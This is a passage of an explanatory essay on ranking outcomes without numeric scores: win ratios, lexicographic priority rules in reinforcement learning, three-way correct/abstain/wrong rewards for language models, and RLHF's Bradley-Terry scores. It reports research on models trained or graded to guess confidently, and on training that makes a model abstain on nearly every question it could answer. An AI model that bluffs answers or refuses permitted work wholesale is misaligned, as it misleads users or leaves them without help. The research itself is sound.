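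Ajufo and colleagues also criticise the win ratio for ignoring ties. A treatment with 3 wins, 1 loss and 96 ties has a win ratio of 3, and so does one with 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties. The *win odds* counts each tie as half a win for each side, which gives 51/49, or 1.04, in the first case and 70/30, or 2.33, in the second. The two measures always agree on which treatment is better, so ignoring ties exaggerates an advantage without changing its direction.

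### Choosing whom to compare

Wang and colleagues prefer to match treated and untreated patients with similar risks, but suggest comparing every treated patient with every untreated one if matching is impractical. Even and Josse show that these two ways of forming pairs can lead to opposite recommendations.

In an invented example, 60% of patients have a mild form of a disease and 40% have a deadly form. Without treatment, patients with the mild form stay mildly ill and those with the deadly form die. A drug makes patients with the mild form severely ill but cures the deadly form. If researchers compare every treated patient with every untreated patient, the treated patient loses only when both have the mild form, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. The drug therefore wins 64% of the time, although it harms most of the people who take it. If researchers compare only patients with the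 same form, the drug wins 40% of the time.

Even and Josse distinguish three quantities that a trial might try to estimate:

- The chance that a given patient would do better with the treatment than without it. They regard this as the ideal measure, but no trial can observe it directly, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't.
- The chance that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one. Comparing all possible pairs estimates this, and it is the pairwise-win criterion applied to the whole population.
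- The chance that a treated patient does better than an untreated patient with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and severity of illness. This is their own proposal, and researchers can estimate it by pairing each patient with the most similar one in the other group.

Their proposal comes closer to answering the question a patient would ask, and it can work without a randomised trial if researchers have recorded every characteristic that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. But the matched result is not always the better guide to a decision. In the invented case, following it would mean withholding the drug and letting 40% of patients die to keep the other 60% from becoming more ill. Matching pairs more carefully doesn't help, because each pair still counts once, whether the drug saved a life or made a mild illness worse. The best policy is to give the drug only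 to patients with the deadly form, and researchers could discover this by looking at the two forms separately.

Even and Josse also reanalysed CRASH-3, a trial of tranexamic acid for traumatic brain injury with more than 12,000 patients in 29 countries. Their measure gave statistically significant results, while the usual methods did not. The measures estimate different quantities, so this difference doesn't show that the usual methods missed a real effect. It is a reason for researchers to decide which quantity they want before they see the results.

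## Absolute priority for avoiding the worst outcome

The win ratio compares deaths first within each pair of patients, but a treatment that causes more deaths can still win more pairs. A *priority rule* instead selects the treatment with the lowest overall death rate, and compares cure rates only if the death rates are exactly equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

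The rule doesn't require assigning numbers to the outcomes, and it respects stochastic dominance. It selects the gentle drug, which cures 60% of patients and kills nobody, over the harsh one, which cures 70% and kills 20%.

A rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding death has a break-even probability of 1. If a patient can safely stay ill, the rule rejects every treatment that carries any risk of death. If all the options are risky, it picks the one with the lowest risk of death, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose one drug cures 95,000 patients in 100,000 and kills 5,000, while another kills 4,999 and leaves the rest ill. The rule picks the second drug, giving up 95,000 cures to prevent one death.

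### Expected utility without continuity

A priority rule violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between a cure and death is exactly as good as staying ill. But it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions (completeness, transitivity and independence). The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what these three conditions alone imply in the early 1950s, and *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives a version for a finite set of outcomes. A person's preferences meet the three conditions if and only if a list of utility functions, in order of priority, can represent them. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility on the first function, and uses each later function only to break ties.

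The list always needs fewer functions than there are outcomes, so two are enough for cured, ill and dead. If avoiding deaths comes first, the top function gives 0 for death and 1 otherwise, and the tie-breaker gives 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

Blume and colleagues take a similar example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching a target level of wealth, which might explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. A doctor who likewise put reaching the best outcome first would maximise cures and use deaths only to break ties, with a break-even probability of 0.

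Because the rule satisfies independence, a plan that is best before a test result arrives is still best afterwards, which is not always true with quantiles or pairwise comparisons.

In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1971) derives Hausner's result more simply and explains where the levels come from. In effect, he groups differences between outcomes by whether they can offset one another, and each group becomes a level of priority. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) extend this kind of result to people who cannot compare every pair of lotteries.

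### Infinite and very large penalties

*Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* argues that death would need an infinitely negative reward to stop cures from compensating for it. But a reward of minus infinity makes all treatments that risk death equally bad, whereas the priority rule would select the safest of them. An infinite penalty also makes learning from experience difficult, because after a single death a treatment's average reward stays at minus infinity however many later patients survive.

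A large finite penalty works better. Score a cure as 1, staying ill as 0 and death as −M. The safer of two treatments then has the higher expected reward whenever

M × (difference in death rates) > (difference in cure rates).

Two treatments' cure rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. So if, whenever two treatments' death rates differ, they differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, a penalty above 1,000 ranks all the treatments as the priority rule does. Some penalty is large enough for any given finite list of treatments, but no single penalty works for every list, because another list could include death rates that are even closer together.

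Replacing the average with another formula wouldn't help either. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) cites a well-known result that no single number can represent a strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously. Each possible death rate would need its own range of scores, to leave room for different cure rates, and these ranges couldn't overlap. Each range would therefore contain a fraction that no other range contains. One can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the death rates between 0 and 1, so there are too few separate ranges.

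### A hierarchical algorithm for choosing treatments

Joppen and Fürnkranz designed their hierarchical algorithm for a program that treats one patient after another and learns from the results. The designer supplies several groupings of the outcomes, in order of priority. For the treatment problem there are two: a coarse one that distinguishes only "dead" from "not dead", and the full ranking. To choose a treatment, the program does the following:

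1. Using the coarse grouping, it finds the treatment with the best Borda score.
2. It compares every other treatment with this one and discards any that is significantly worse.
3. If more than one treatment remains, it repeats the process with the full ranking and chooses the best.

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested the algorithm on four imaginary treatments. They gave death a score of 0 and scored the wellbeing of surviving patients up to a maximum of 1. The last column of the table shows what the averages would be if death scored −1.

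| Treatment | Result | Average, death at 0 | Average, death at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 80% reach 1, 20% die | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Very risky | 20% reach 1, 80% die | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Mild | Everyone at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| None | Everyone at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each program treated 500 patients per run. Joppen and Fürnkranz tested eleven values of the exploration constant, which sets how strongly a program favours treatments it has tried less often, and averaged the results over 20 runs for each value. With the constant at 0.4, the standard numerical method had an average of 80.45 deaths per run and an average wellbeing of 0.78. The hierarchical algorithm had 4.6 deaths and a wellbeing of 0.699. The simpler ordinal algorithm performed much like the numerical one, with 84.45 deaths and a wellbeing of 0.784.

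The hierarchical program still killed a few patients because it had to try the dangerous treatments to learn that they were dangerous. More exploration raised its deaths from 2.4 per run at an exploration constant of 0.2 to 33.3 at a constant of 2.

### Could a numerical score have done the same?

Joppen and Fürnkranz write that the aim of minimising deaths first "can not be modeled as a numerical score". This is true in general, but a numerical score can model that aim for these four treatments. If death scores x, the risky treatment averages 0.8 + 0.2x, which falls below the mild treatment's 0.7 once x is below −0.5. With death at −1, the mild treatment has the best average, and the priority rule also selects it.

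The experiment compared a program designed to avoid deaths first with programs whose scores made the risky treatment the best choice. With death scored at 0, no treatment at 0.6 and full wellbeing at 1, three patients restored to full wellbeing offset two deaths. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that the result is unsurprising, since the other programs maximise wellbeing directly. The experiment is good evidence that the hierarchical algorithm does what its designers intended, but it doesn't test a numerical program with a heavier penalty for death.

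The required penalty also depends on the treatments available. If the risky treatment killed only one patient in 10,000 and brought everyone else to full wellbeing, the mild treatment would have the better average only if the score for death were below −2,999.

A heavy penalty also makes small differences between treatments harder to detect in practice. The standard method is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer who sets death at −10 has to compress an 11-point range into 1 point. The gap between the mild treatment and no treatment then shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.009, and the program needs far more patients to detect it. The hierarchical algorithm avoids this by comparing deaths and wellbeing separately. This seems to me a better argument for the algorithm than the claim that no number would work.

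### When death rates are almost equal

*VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that lower priorities would hardly ever matter under a strict ranking. Suppose someone cares about immortality absolutely more than about the colour of their socks. If one colour might give them even a slightly better chance of immortality, they should keep thinking about which one it is instead of choosing by taste. The post suggests that taste would decide only in unusual cases, such as when time runs out, so one could usually just maximise the expected value of the top priority.

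The same objection applies to priorities for machines. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example of aims with absolute priorities. Asimov's robots must protect people from harm before they obey orders. A robot that followed this ranking strictly might never obey an order, because it could almost always do something else that made an accident slightly less likely.

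In medicine, a program has only estimates of the death rates. If two drugs are equally safe but 2.01% of patients have died on one and 2.02% on the other, a strict rule picks the first because of a chance difference, however many more patients the second cures. Designers therefore tolerate small differences in death rates, which brings back a trade-off between deaths and cures.

In Joppen and Fürnkranz's algorithm, the tolerance comes from the significance test. Their test discards a treatment if a statistic called z exceeds 0.65, a low bar compared with 1.64 for a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose the program has given each of two treatments to n patients, and one has killed nobody while the other has killed a share d. When the program compares deaths, their formula gives roughly

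z = d × √(1.5n),

so the test misses any death rate below about 0.53/√n. This is 11% after 25 patients on each treatment, 3.4% after 250 and 1.1% after 2,500.

After 250 patients on each option, a treatment that had killed 3% would pass the test. The program would then compare the full results and rank a treatment that cured 4%, killed 3% and left the rest ill above no treatment. It would accept three deaths for four cures because of the sample size, without anyone having judged that trade acceptable. The tolerance shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the program gets closer to a true priority rule.

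A fixed tolerance creates a different problem. Suppose a hospital ignores differences in death rates of less than one percentage point:

| | Cured | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% | 0% |
| Drug B | 60% | 0.8% |
| Drug C | 70% | 1.6% |

B beats A and C beats B because the difference in deaths in each comparison is within the tolerance. But A beats C because their difference of 1.6 points exceeds it. Hüyük and colleagues give a numerical example of the same kind of cycle.

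Skalse and colleagues avoid the circle by comparing every option with the best one available. Their program estimates separately how well each action serves each aim. For the top aim, it discards actions that are worse than the best one by more than the tolerance, then repeats this with the remaining actions for the next aim. With all three drugs available, it would discard C and choose B. If the hospital stopped offering A, B would become the safest drug left, C would be within the tolerance, and the program would choose C. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though the program would not choose A in either case.

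Small tolerances can also add up over a long task. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for their main algorithms, the total loss on the top aim is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points of death risk and a discount of 0.99 could therefore allow up to 10 points of extra risk, with later deaths discounted. The program will find the true priority solution if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer generally can't know this difference in advance.

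### The price of a limit

A designer can also set a limit, such as a death risk of at most 1%, and maximise cures within it. The designer doesn't have to say how many cures offset a death, but the solution implies a number.

Suppose a hospital can give the harsh drug to some patients and the gentle one to the rest. The harsh drug kills 20% of those who take it, so the hospital can give it to 5% of patients without exceeding the 1% limit on deaths. The cure rate is then 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 70% = 60.5%. With a limit of 2%, the hospital could give the harsh drug to 10% of patients and cure 61%. Each percentage point added to the limit therefore raises the cure rate by half a point.

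This rate is the limit's *Lagrange multiplier*, usually written λ. A standard way to find the best policy under a limit is to maximise

cure rate − λ × (death rate − 1%)

and adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. In this example λ ends up at 0.5. A program with rewards of 1 for a cure, 0 for staying ill and −0.5 for death would rate the two drugs as equally good, since 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the penalty were any smaller, it would give everyone the harsh drug, and if it were any larger, it would give everyone the gentle one.

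With these drugs, the 1% limit has the effect of scoring a death as half as bad as a cure is good, which few doctors would knowingly do. If the harsh drug cured 90% of patients instead of 70%, the same limit would imply a penalty of 1.5. The penalty for a death therefore depends on the limit and the drugs available, and not directly on how bad the designer thinks a death is.

Deaths don't affect the program's choice below the limit, but above it no number of cures would justify another death. Suppose everyone must receive the same drug, and a new one cures 60.1% of patients and kills 0.9%. Because 0.9% is below the limit, the program would choose the new drug over the gentle one, even though it would cause nine extra deaths for each extra cure.

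Skalse and colleagues argue that a priority rule can be preferable to a limit when nobody knows what level of safety is possible. If a disease kills at least 3% of patients whatever doctors do, no policy can meet a 1% limit, but the priority rule still selects the policy with the fewest deaths. They regard priorities and limits as different in kind, while Hüyük and colleagues treat limits as a special case of priorities. Both views make sense. A designer can turn a priority into a limit by giving no further credit for lowering the death rate below 1%.

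One of Skalse and colleagues' methods uses multipliers, which are weights that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. In the treatment example, the program would learn how low it could bring the death rate, and maximise cures while keeping the death rate within a small margin of that level. It would do both at once, at different speeds, as the margin gradually shrank to zero. The multiplier rises when the death rate is above the margin and falls when it is below. At each step, the program improves a weighted sum of the two aims, much as a program with ordinary rewards would, but the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed penalty because the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights.

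### Results in simulated tasks

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic programs with three that worked under limits. In one task, a program had to cross a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, and each step had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. One lexicographic program was the safest of the six but never earned any reward. The other two were about as safe as two of the programs with limits and earned more reward than all three of them.

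Skalse and colleagues consider their results favourable overall, and for most practical purposes the two programs that earned more reward were better. But if safety has strict priority, the program that earned no reward did best, because it was the safest. It may have stayed away from the goal because every route was risky, or it may have failed to learn the task.

In another task, programs had to drive a car through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions as the first priority and reaching the destination as the second. None of them crashed noticeably less often than a program acting at random, but they all got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, which is fair if the lower-priority aim is harmless in itself. With a real car, it would be better for a program that couldn't learn to avoid collisions to stop driving.

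The lexicographic programs also are not guaranteed to be safe during training. Like the program in the medicine experiment, they may cause harm while they learn what to avoid, so the priority applies only to the finished policy. This would matter if they were trained in a hospital rather than in a simulation.

### Inferring priorities from choices

A designer may not know which priorities doctors follow, or whether they treat them as absolute. Hüyük and colleagues developed a method called LORI that infers this from choices between pairs of options. It estimates several reward functions, their order of priority, and how large a difference on each must be before it counts. If two options differ too little on the top function, the choice depends on the next one. The model includes some randomness because people are not perfectly consistent.

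Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. The simulated experts wanted first to keep the average white blood cell count, which chemotherapy lowers, at 5 or above, and then to shrink the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of their preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a similar method that learns a single reward. The improvement is modest, and the test favoured LORI because the experts' preferences came from a priority model. When the researchers generated the preferences from a single reward instead, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin.

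They also studied how the United States allocated donated livers in 2019. They measured each patient's need by estimated survival without a transplant, and benefit by the estimated extra survival a particular liver would bring. Under the single-reward method, one day's difference in need offset about 1.6 days' difference in benefit, at every level of need. Under LORI, the rate was roughly constant only while the difference in need was below 60 days. Above 65 days, almost no benefit was large enough to outweigh the difference in need.

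Need therefore did not have absolute priority, because benefit could still decide between patients with similar need. Hüyük and colleagues consider the result consistent with American practice, in which hospitals receive offers of livers for their sickest patients first, and doctors may decline an offer to wait for a more suitable organ. The 65-day threshold is an estimate of the combined effect of these decisions and was not written into the rules.

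## Correct, abstain, wrong: three-way rewards for language models

When someone asks a language model a factual question, the model can answer correctly, decline to answer or answer wrongly. Most people would rank the outcomes in that order, since a wrong answer can mislead. OpenAI specifies the same ranking for its models but gives no numbers, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). If avoiding wrong answers took absolute priority, the model would be of little use, because almost every answer carries some risk of error and it would say "I don't know" to nearly every question. Developers therefore need some trade-off between correct and wrong answers, and the rewards for the three outcomes determine it.

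### The confidence at which answering pays

Declining to answer, or *abstaining*, is the middle outcome, like a draw. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The formula used for win, draw and loss gives a threshold of L/(1 + L), and answering has the higher expected score when the model's chance of being correct is above it. Ordinary test scoring, which is 1/0/0 for correct, abstain and wrong, has no penalty, so the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. With 1/0/−1, the threshold is 1/2.

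A penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers sets the threshold at t, so a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. The designer can instead give wrong answers 0 and award t points for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer. All three schemes have the same threshold because they are positive affine transformations of one another.

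### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under 1/0/0 scoring, guessing is the right strategy because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so it earns slightly more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

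OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* traces these errors, known as hallucinations, to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. It argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because later training could teach the model to abstain. But developers compare models by their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing.

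Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims. The 2026 article illustrates the effect on rankings with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

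A few benchmarks do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of factual knowledge, takes off a point for each wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, report that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much benchmark scoring contributes to hallucination in today's models. Developers can use other rewards in training, and Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

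### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. Some exams for people already do this, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. If the penalty is hidden, its size partly determines which model scores highest, because a high penalty favors models that abstain often and a low one favors models that rarely do. If the penalty is stated, one model can adapt to every threshold.

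They accept that the thresholds may be arbitrary or even random. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can adjust to them, but it doesn't help a hospital decide how sure a medical chatbot should be before it answers.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests four models. In the simplest version of the experiment, each model answered the SimpleQA questions normally, and then again with a consistency check. For the check, it answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.

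| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct with check | Abstained with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 1% | 28% | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 7% | 44% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 4% | 47% | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 34% | 46% | 20% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the check looks harmful for every model. For Gemini, it removes 10 correct answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. For the other models, a penalty of 0.2 to 0.4 points is enough.

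A penalty of 1 therefore favours the check even if the question doesn't mention the scoring. Stating the penalty has a different benefit because it lets a model adjust. Kalai and colleagues also found an improvement when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but they used a different method there, in which the model had to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The models abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

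### TruthRL: training with three rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1/0/−1 as a training reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then makes answers that earn more than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The paper trained two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from the CRAG benchmark, with and without retrieved documents.

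The table gives the results for Llama on CRAG with documents. The two-way reward gives −1 for both abstaining and a wrong answer.

| Reward for correct / abstain / wrong | Break-even probability | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| 1 / −1 / −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
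| 1 / 0.5 / −1 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

As the formula predicts, the model abstains more and makes fewer errors when the break-even probability is higher. The two-way reward almost eliminates abstention. This result provides the direct evidence that Kalai and colleagues' argument lacked, at least for rewards used in training.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. However, they judge the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, a measure that itself favors answering whenever the chance of being correct is above 1/2. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 removes 6.1 correct answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it improves the score if a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty for an error is more than about 1.7 points. With a penalty of 3, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher. The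 experiment is good evidence that the reward values control the model's caution, but it can't show which level of caution is right.

Some results suggest that TruthRL makes the model more selective about when to abstain, not just more reluctant to answer. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the model with the two-way reward was wrong almost every time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7%, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

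Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The results were slightly worse, perhaps because the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

### What standardising does to the rewards

GRPO doesn't use the rewards directly. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. With only two reward levels, this removes the designer's numbers completely. If a share q of the answers earn the higher reward a and the rest earn b, the standard deviation is (a − b)√(q(1 − q)). The standardised reward for a better answer is then

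(a − b)(1 − q) / ((a − b)√(q(1 − q))) = √((1 − q)/q),

which contains neither a nor b. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore produce the same training signal as 1 and −1, or 1 and −100.

Standardising three-level rewards removes only their shift and positive scale, so the relative spacing between levels still matters. Suppose a group of four answers has one correct answer, two abstentions and one wrong answer. If these outcomes earn 1, 0 and −1 respectively, the standardised values are 1.41, 0 and −1.41, and training neither encourages nor discourages the abstentions. If the wrong answer earns −9 instead, the values become 0.74, 0.49 and −1.72, so training encourages the abstentions as well as the correct answer.

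But a group may contain only two of the three outcomes, and then the spacing between rewards again has no effect. Che and colleagues show that this matters for a model that rarely answers. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's standardised reward is 2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty is in effect 1, so training pushes the model towards answering whenever it would be correct more than half the time. A model that would be correct 60% of the time is therefore pushed to answer, although a penalty of 9 should require 90%.

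Che and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation and by training a small decision layer on an otherwise fixed language model with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Methods that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keep the penalty's size. TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so this problem doesn't change its threshold.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that raising the reward for abstaining also raises the group's average, so correct answers are reinforced less. They therefore standardise the TruthRL rewards first, then adjust only the value for abstaining. The adjustment is 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct.

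A fixed threshold of 1/2 already leads a model to answer easy questions and decline hard ones, although Pan and colleagues say it treats all questions as equally difficult and present their adjustment as an improvement. The adjustment is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when p is above 1/2, so it strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on 656 questions and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions that have no answer. In the comparison of adjustment strengths, the full adjustment gave better abstention scores than plain TruthRL on 17 of 31 data sets, with almost the same accuracy. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because 17 is barely more than half and each result comes from a single training run. A smaller adjustment made abstention and accuracy collapse, which suggests the training is unstable.

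UCPO, another method from 2026, computes the value of abstaining separately. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), UCPO ignores any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. This avoids the problem of the lone answer among abstentions, but it also discards groups in which every attempted answer is wrong, where learning to abstain would be most useful.

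### When training ends in silence

A more serious objection, from Che and colleagues, is that penalising errors in training may teach a model to abstain from everything. If most questions are too hard, the penalties make abstaining more likely. The same parameters affect every question, so the model also starts to abstain on easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it has few chances to learn that answering easy questions would earn more reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this safeguard weakens as the model gets close to always abstaining. Meanwhile, training appears to be working because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero.

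Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mix of questions on which always answering would lose points. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 questions that the model could mostly answer. When forced to answer them, it was still correct at least 94% of the time. The collapse did not occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering by the tenth step, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

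This is convincing evidence that the collapse can happen, but not that it is common. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, and the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem partly because its data were more favourable. That fits the results with documents, where Llama had more correct than wrong answers before training. Without documents, however, Qwen2.5 7B started with 30.6% correct and 48.1% wrong on CRAG, and it still answered about a third of the questions after TruthRL.

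They remedy this by making the model answer every question during training and report a probability that the answer is correct. The reward for the report is 1 minus the squared error, known as the *Brier score*. This reward is highest on average when the reported probability is accurate. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and withholds answers whose reported probability falls below it.

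If the Brier score were the only reward, a model that is correct 30% of the time and reports 0.3 would earn 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 would earn 1. Che and colleagues remove this incentive to be wrong by adding a reward of more than 1 for a correct answer. In their tests with a reward of 2, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the probabilities from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

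### Whether models follow the threshold

A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident but correct only 80% of the time. With a penalty of 9, it will answer and score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

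Even a model with accurate confidence may not act on it:

- *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for errors. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, as it should, but they kept answering, and their average scores on two difficult benchmarks fell below zero.
- In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was too cautious instead. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%.

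Training a model with the threshold in the prompt has had limited success. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes one experiment in which the model's decisions remained insensitive to the stated threshold, and another in which a single model responded only weakly to different penalties. Models trained separately for each penalty did better. The same review cites evidence that models respond far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The two are mathematically interchangeable, and a small test by Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with either wording, so the difference in response may vary between models.

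### Different questions, different stakes

Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers may suit a quiz, but in medicine it would encourage a model to answer when it is only 51% likely to be correct. Developers can train a separate model for each field, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies three-way rewards to medical exam questions. But the harm from errors also varies within medicine, since a wrong drug dose is much worse than a wrong date for the drug's discovery.

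Users rarely state a threshold, so a model usually has to judge the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and also call the three outcomes "a false trichotomy". A model can also give part of an answer, say that it is guessing, or ask what the user meant. A designer could add these outcomes but would then have to assign a numerical reward to each.

The value of abstaining isn't fixed either. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model stop partway through its reasoning, treats the reward for stopping as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to someone else. A patient loses little when the model abstains if a doctor can take over, but a patient with nobody else to ask may lose much more and might reasonably prefer an answer that is 70% likely to be correct.

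## Learning from human comparisons: does it avoid the trade-off?

Some tasks have a short list of outcomes that are easy to tell apart, such as correct, abstain and wrong, but most requests to a language model do not. For example, nobody could list in advance every grade of answer to a question about a poem. Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better.

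These raters supply only an order, but the most common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), derives numbers from their choices. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, a program that gives every response a score. They then train the language model to get a high average score over many prompts, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

### What the gaps between scores measure

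The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the gap:

r_a − r_b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. Suppose two responses differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, and 99% of raters choose the correct one, so the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. On another prompt, two responses recommend different doses of a drug, and one dose is dangerous. Most raters aren't doctors, so only 60% choose the safe dose, and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A language model trained to maximize the average of these scores would gain more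 from correcting one spelling mistake than from avoiding eleven dangerous doses.

Adding a constant to every score on one prompt would change nothing, because the model must give some response to that prompt. But averaging score gaps across prompts requires a common unit, and Bradley–Terry measures each gap by how consistently people choose one response over the other.

The same thing happens with cured, ill and dead. If raters compare neighbouring outcomes and 99% choose the better one each time, both reward gaps are 4.6 and the break-even probability is 1/2. If 99.9% instead choose illness over death, that gap becomes 6.9 and the break-even probability rises to 0.6. The number of deaths the program accepts therefore depends on whether one rater in 100 or one in 1,000 picks death over illness, perhaps by mistake.

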